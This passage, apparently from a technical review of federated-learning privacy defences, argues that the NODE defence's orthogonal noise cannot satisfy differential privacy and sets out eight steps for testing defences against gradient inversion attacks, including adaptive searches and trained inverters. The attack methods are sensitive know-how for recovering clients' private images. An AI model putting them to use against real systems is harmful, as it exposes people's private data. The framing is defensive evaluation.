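| DP-SGD, σ = 0.004 | 85.1% | 0.29 |
| NODE, noise about 5 times the gradient | 90.3% | 0.24 |
| NODE, noise about 10 times the gradient | 89.3% | 0.08 |

These results are good, but none of the five attacks was trained on NODE's output, and the tests used only three clients and one local step.

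The NODE paper wrongly claims the same differential privacy budget as DP-SGD. NODE adds noise at right angles to the gradient, so the inner product of the true gradient g and the defended gradient g′ always equals ‖g‖². Suppose g = (1, 0) and the noise is (0, 10), so the server receives (1, 10). A candidate image with gradient (1, 0) has an inner product of 1 with this vector, equal to its squared length. Another with gradient (0, 1) has an inner product of 10 but a squared length of 1, so the server can rule it out with certainty. Gaussian noise in every direction would never allow that, and a defence that does cannot satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε. An adaptive search could use the same equation as a condition that the true image must satisfy, but whether this would be enough to find an unknown photograph remains untested.

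The accuracy figures in such comparisons also need careful reading, because a defence can look bad when another group has tuned it badly. With Outpost, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to the undefended model's in Luo and colleagues' test, but it fell from 91.2% to 61.7% in the control framework's test.

### Steps of a fair test

The weaknesses in these studies suggest how to test a defence that has no proven guarantee.

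1. Describe the server's position. State whether it sees single updates or sums, and what it knows about labels, local settings and the defence. Assume that it knows how the defence works, because it can often infer this from the updates.
2. Run the attack without the defence, in the same network and training setup. If it fails there, its failure against the defence means little.
3. Give the search a copy of the defence. It should apply the same pruning or projection to each candidate, estimate any random variables, and wait if the defence switches off.
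4. Tune the attack separately for each defence, including its loss, learning rate and numerical precision. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) does this for a related attack, which reconstructs typical images of a class from a finished model. It keeps the defended models fixed, changes the attack's loss and raises its learning rate tenfold, to see whether a defence had merely upset the standard settings.
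5. Train an inverter on defended gradients from the exact parameters the server sent. Vary the amount of auxiliary data and how closely they resemble the private data, and increase both the training time and the inverter's size until the error stops falling.
6. Compare the results with the prior-only guess. Then repeat the attack with another client's gradient. Any resemblance that remains comes from the prior or from chance.
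7. Attack many targets, early and late in training, after one local step and after many. Report the share of images recovered and the worst cases as well as the average.
8. Measure accuracy in the same runs, with equal tuning for every defence. Include DP-SGD with its clipping bound, noise and ε stated, so that readers can see what a real guarantee would have cost.

The inverter in step 5 takes the most computation because it has to grow with the attacked model. A defence may therefore face a strong attacker only when it is tested on networks too small to be realistic.
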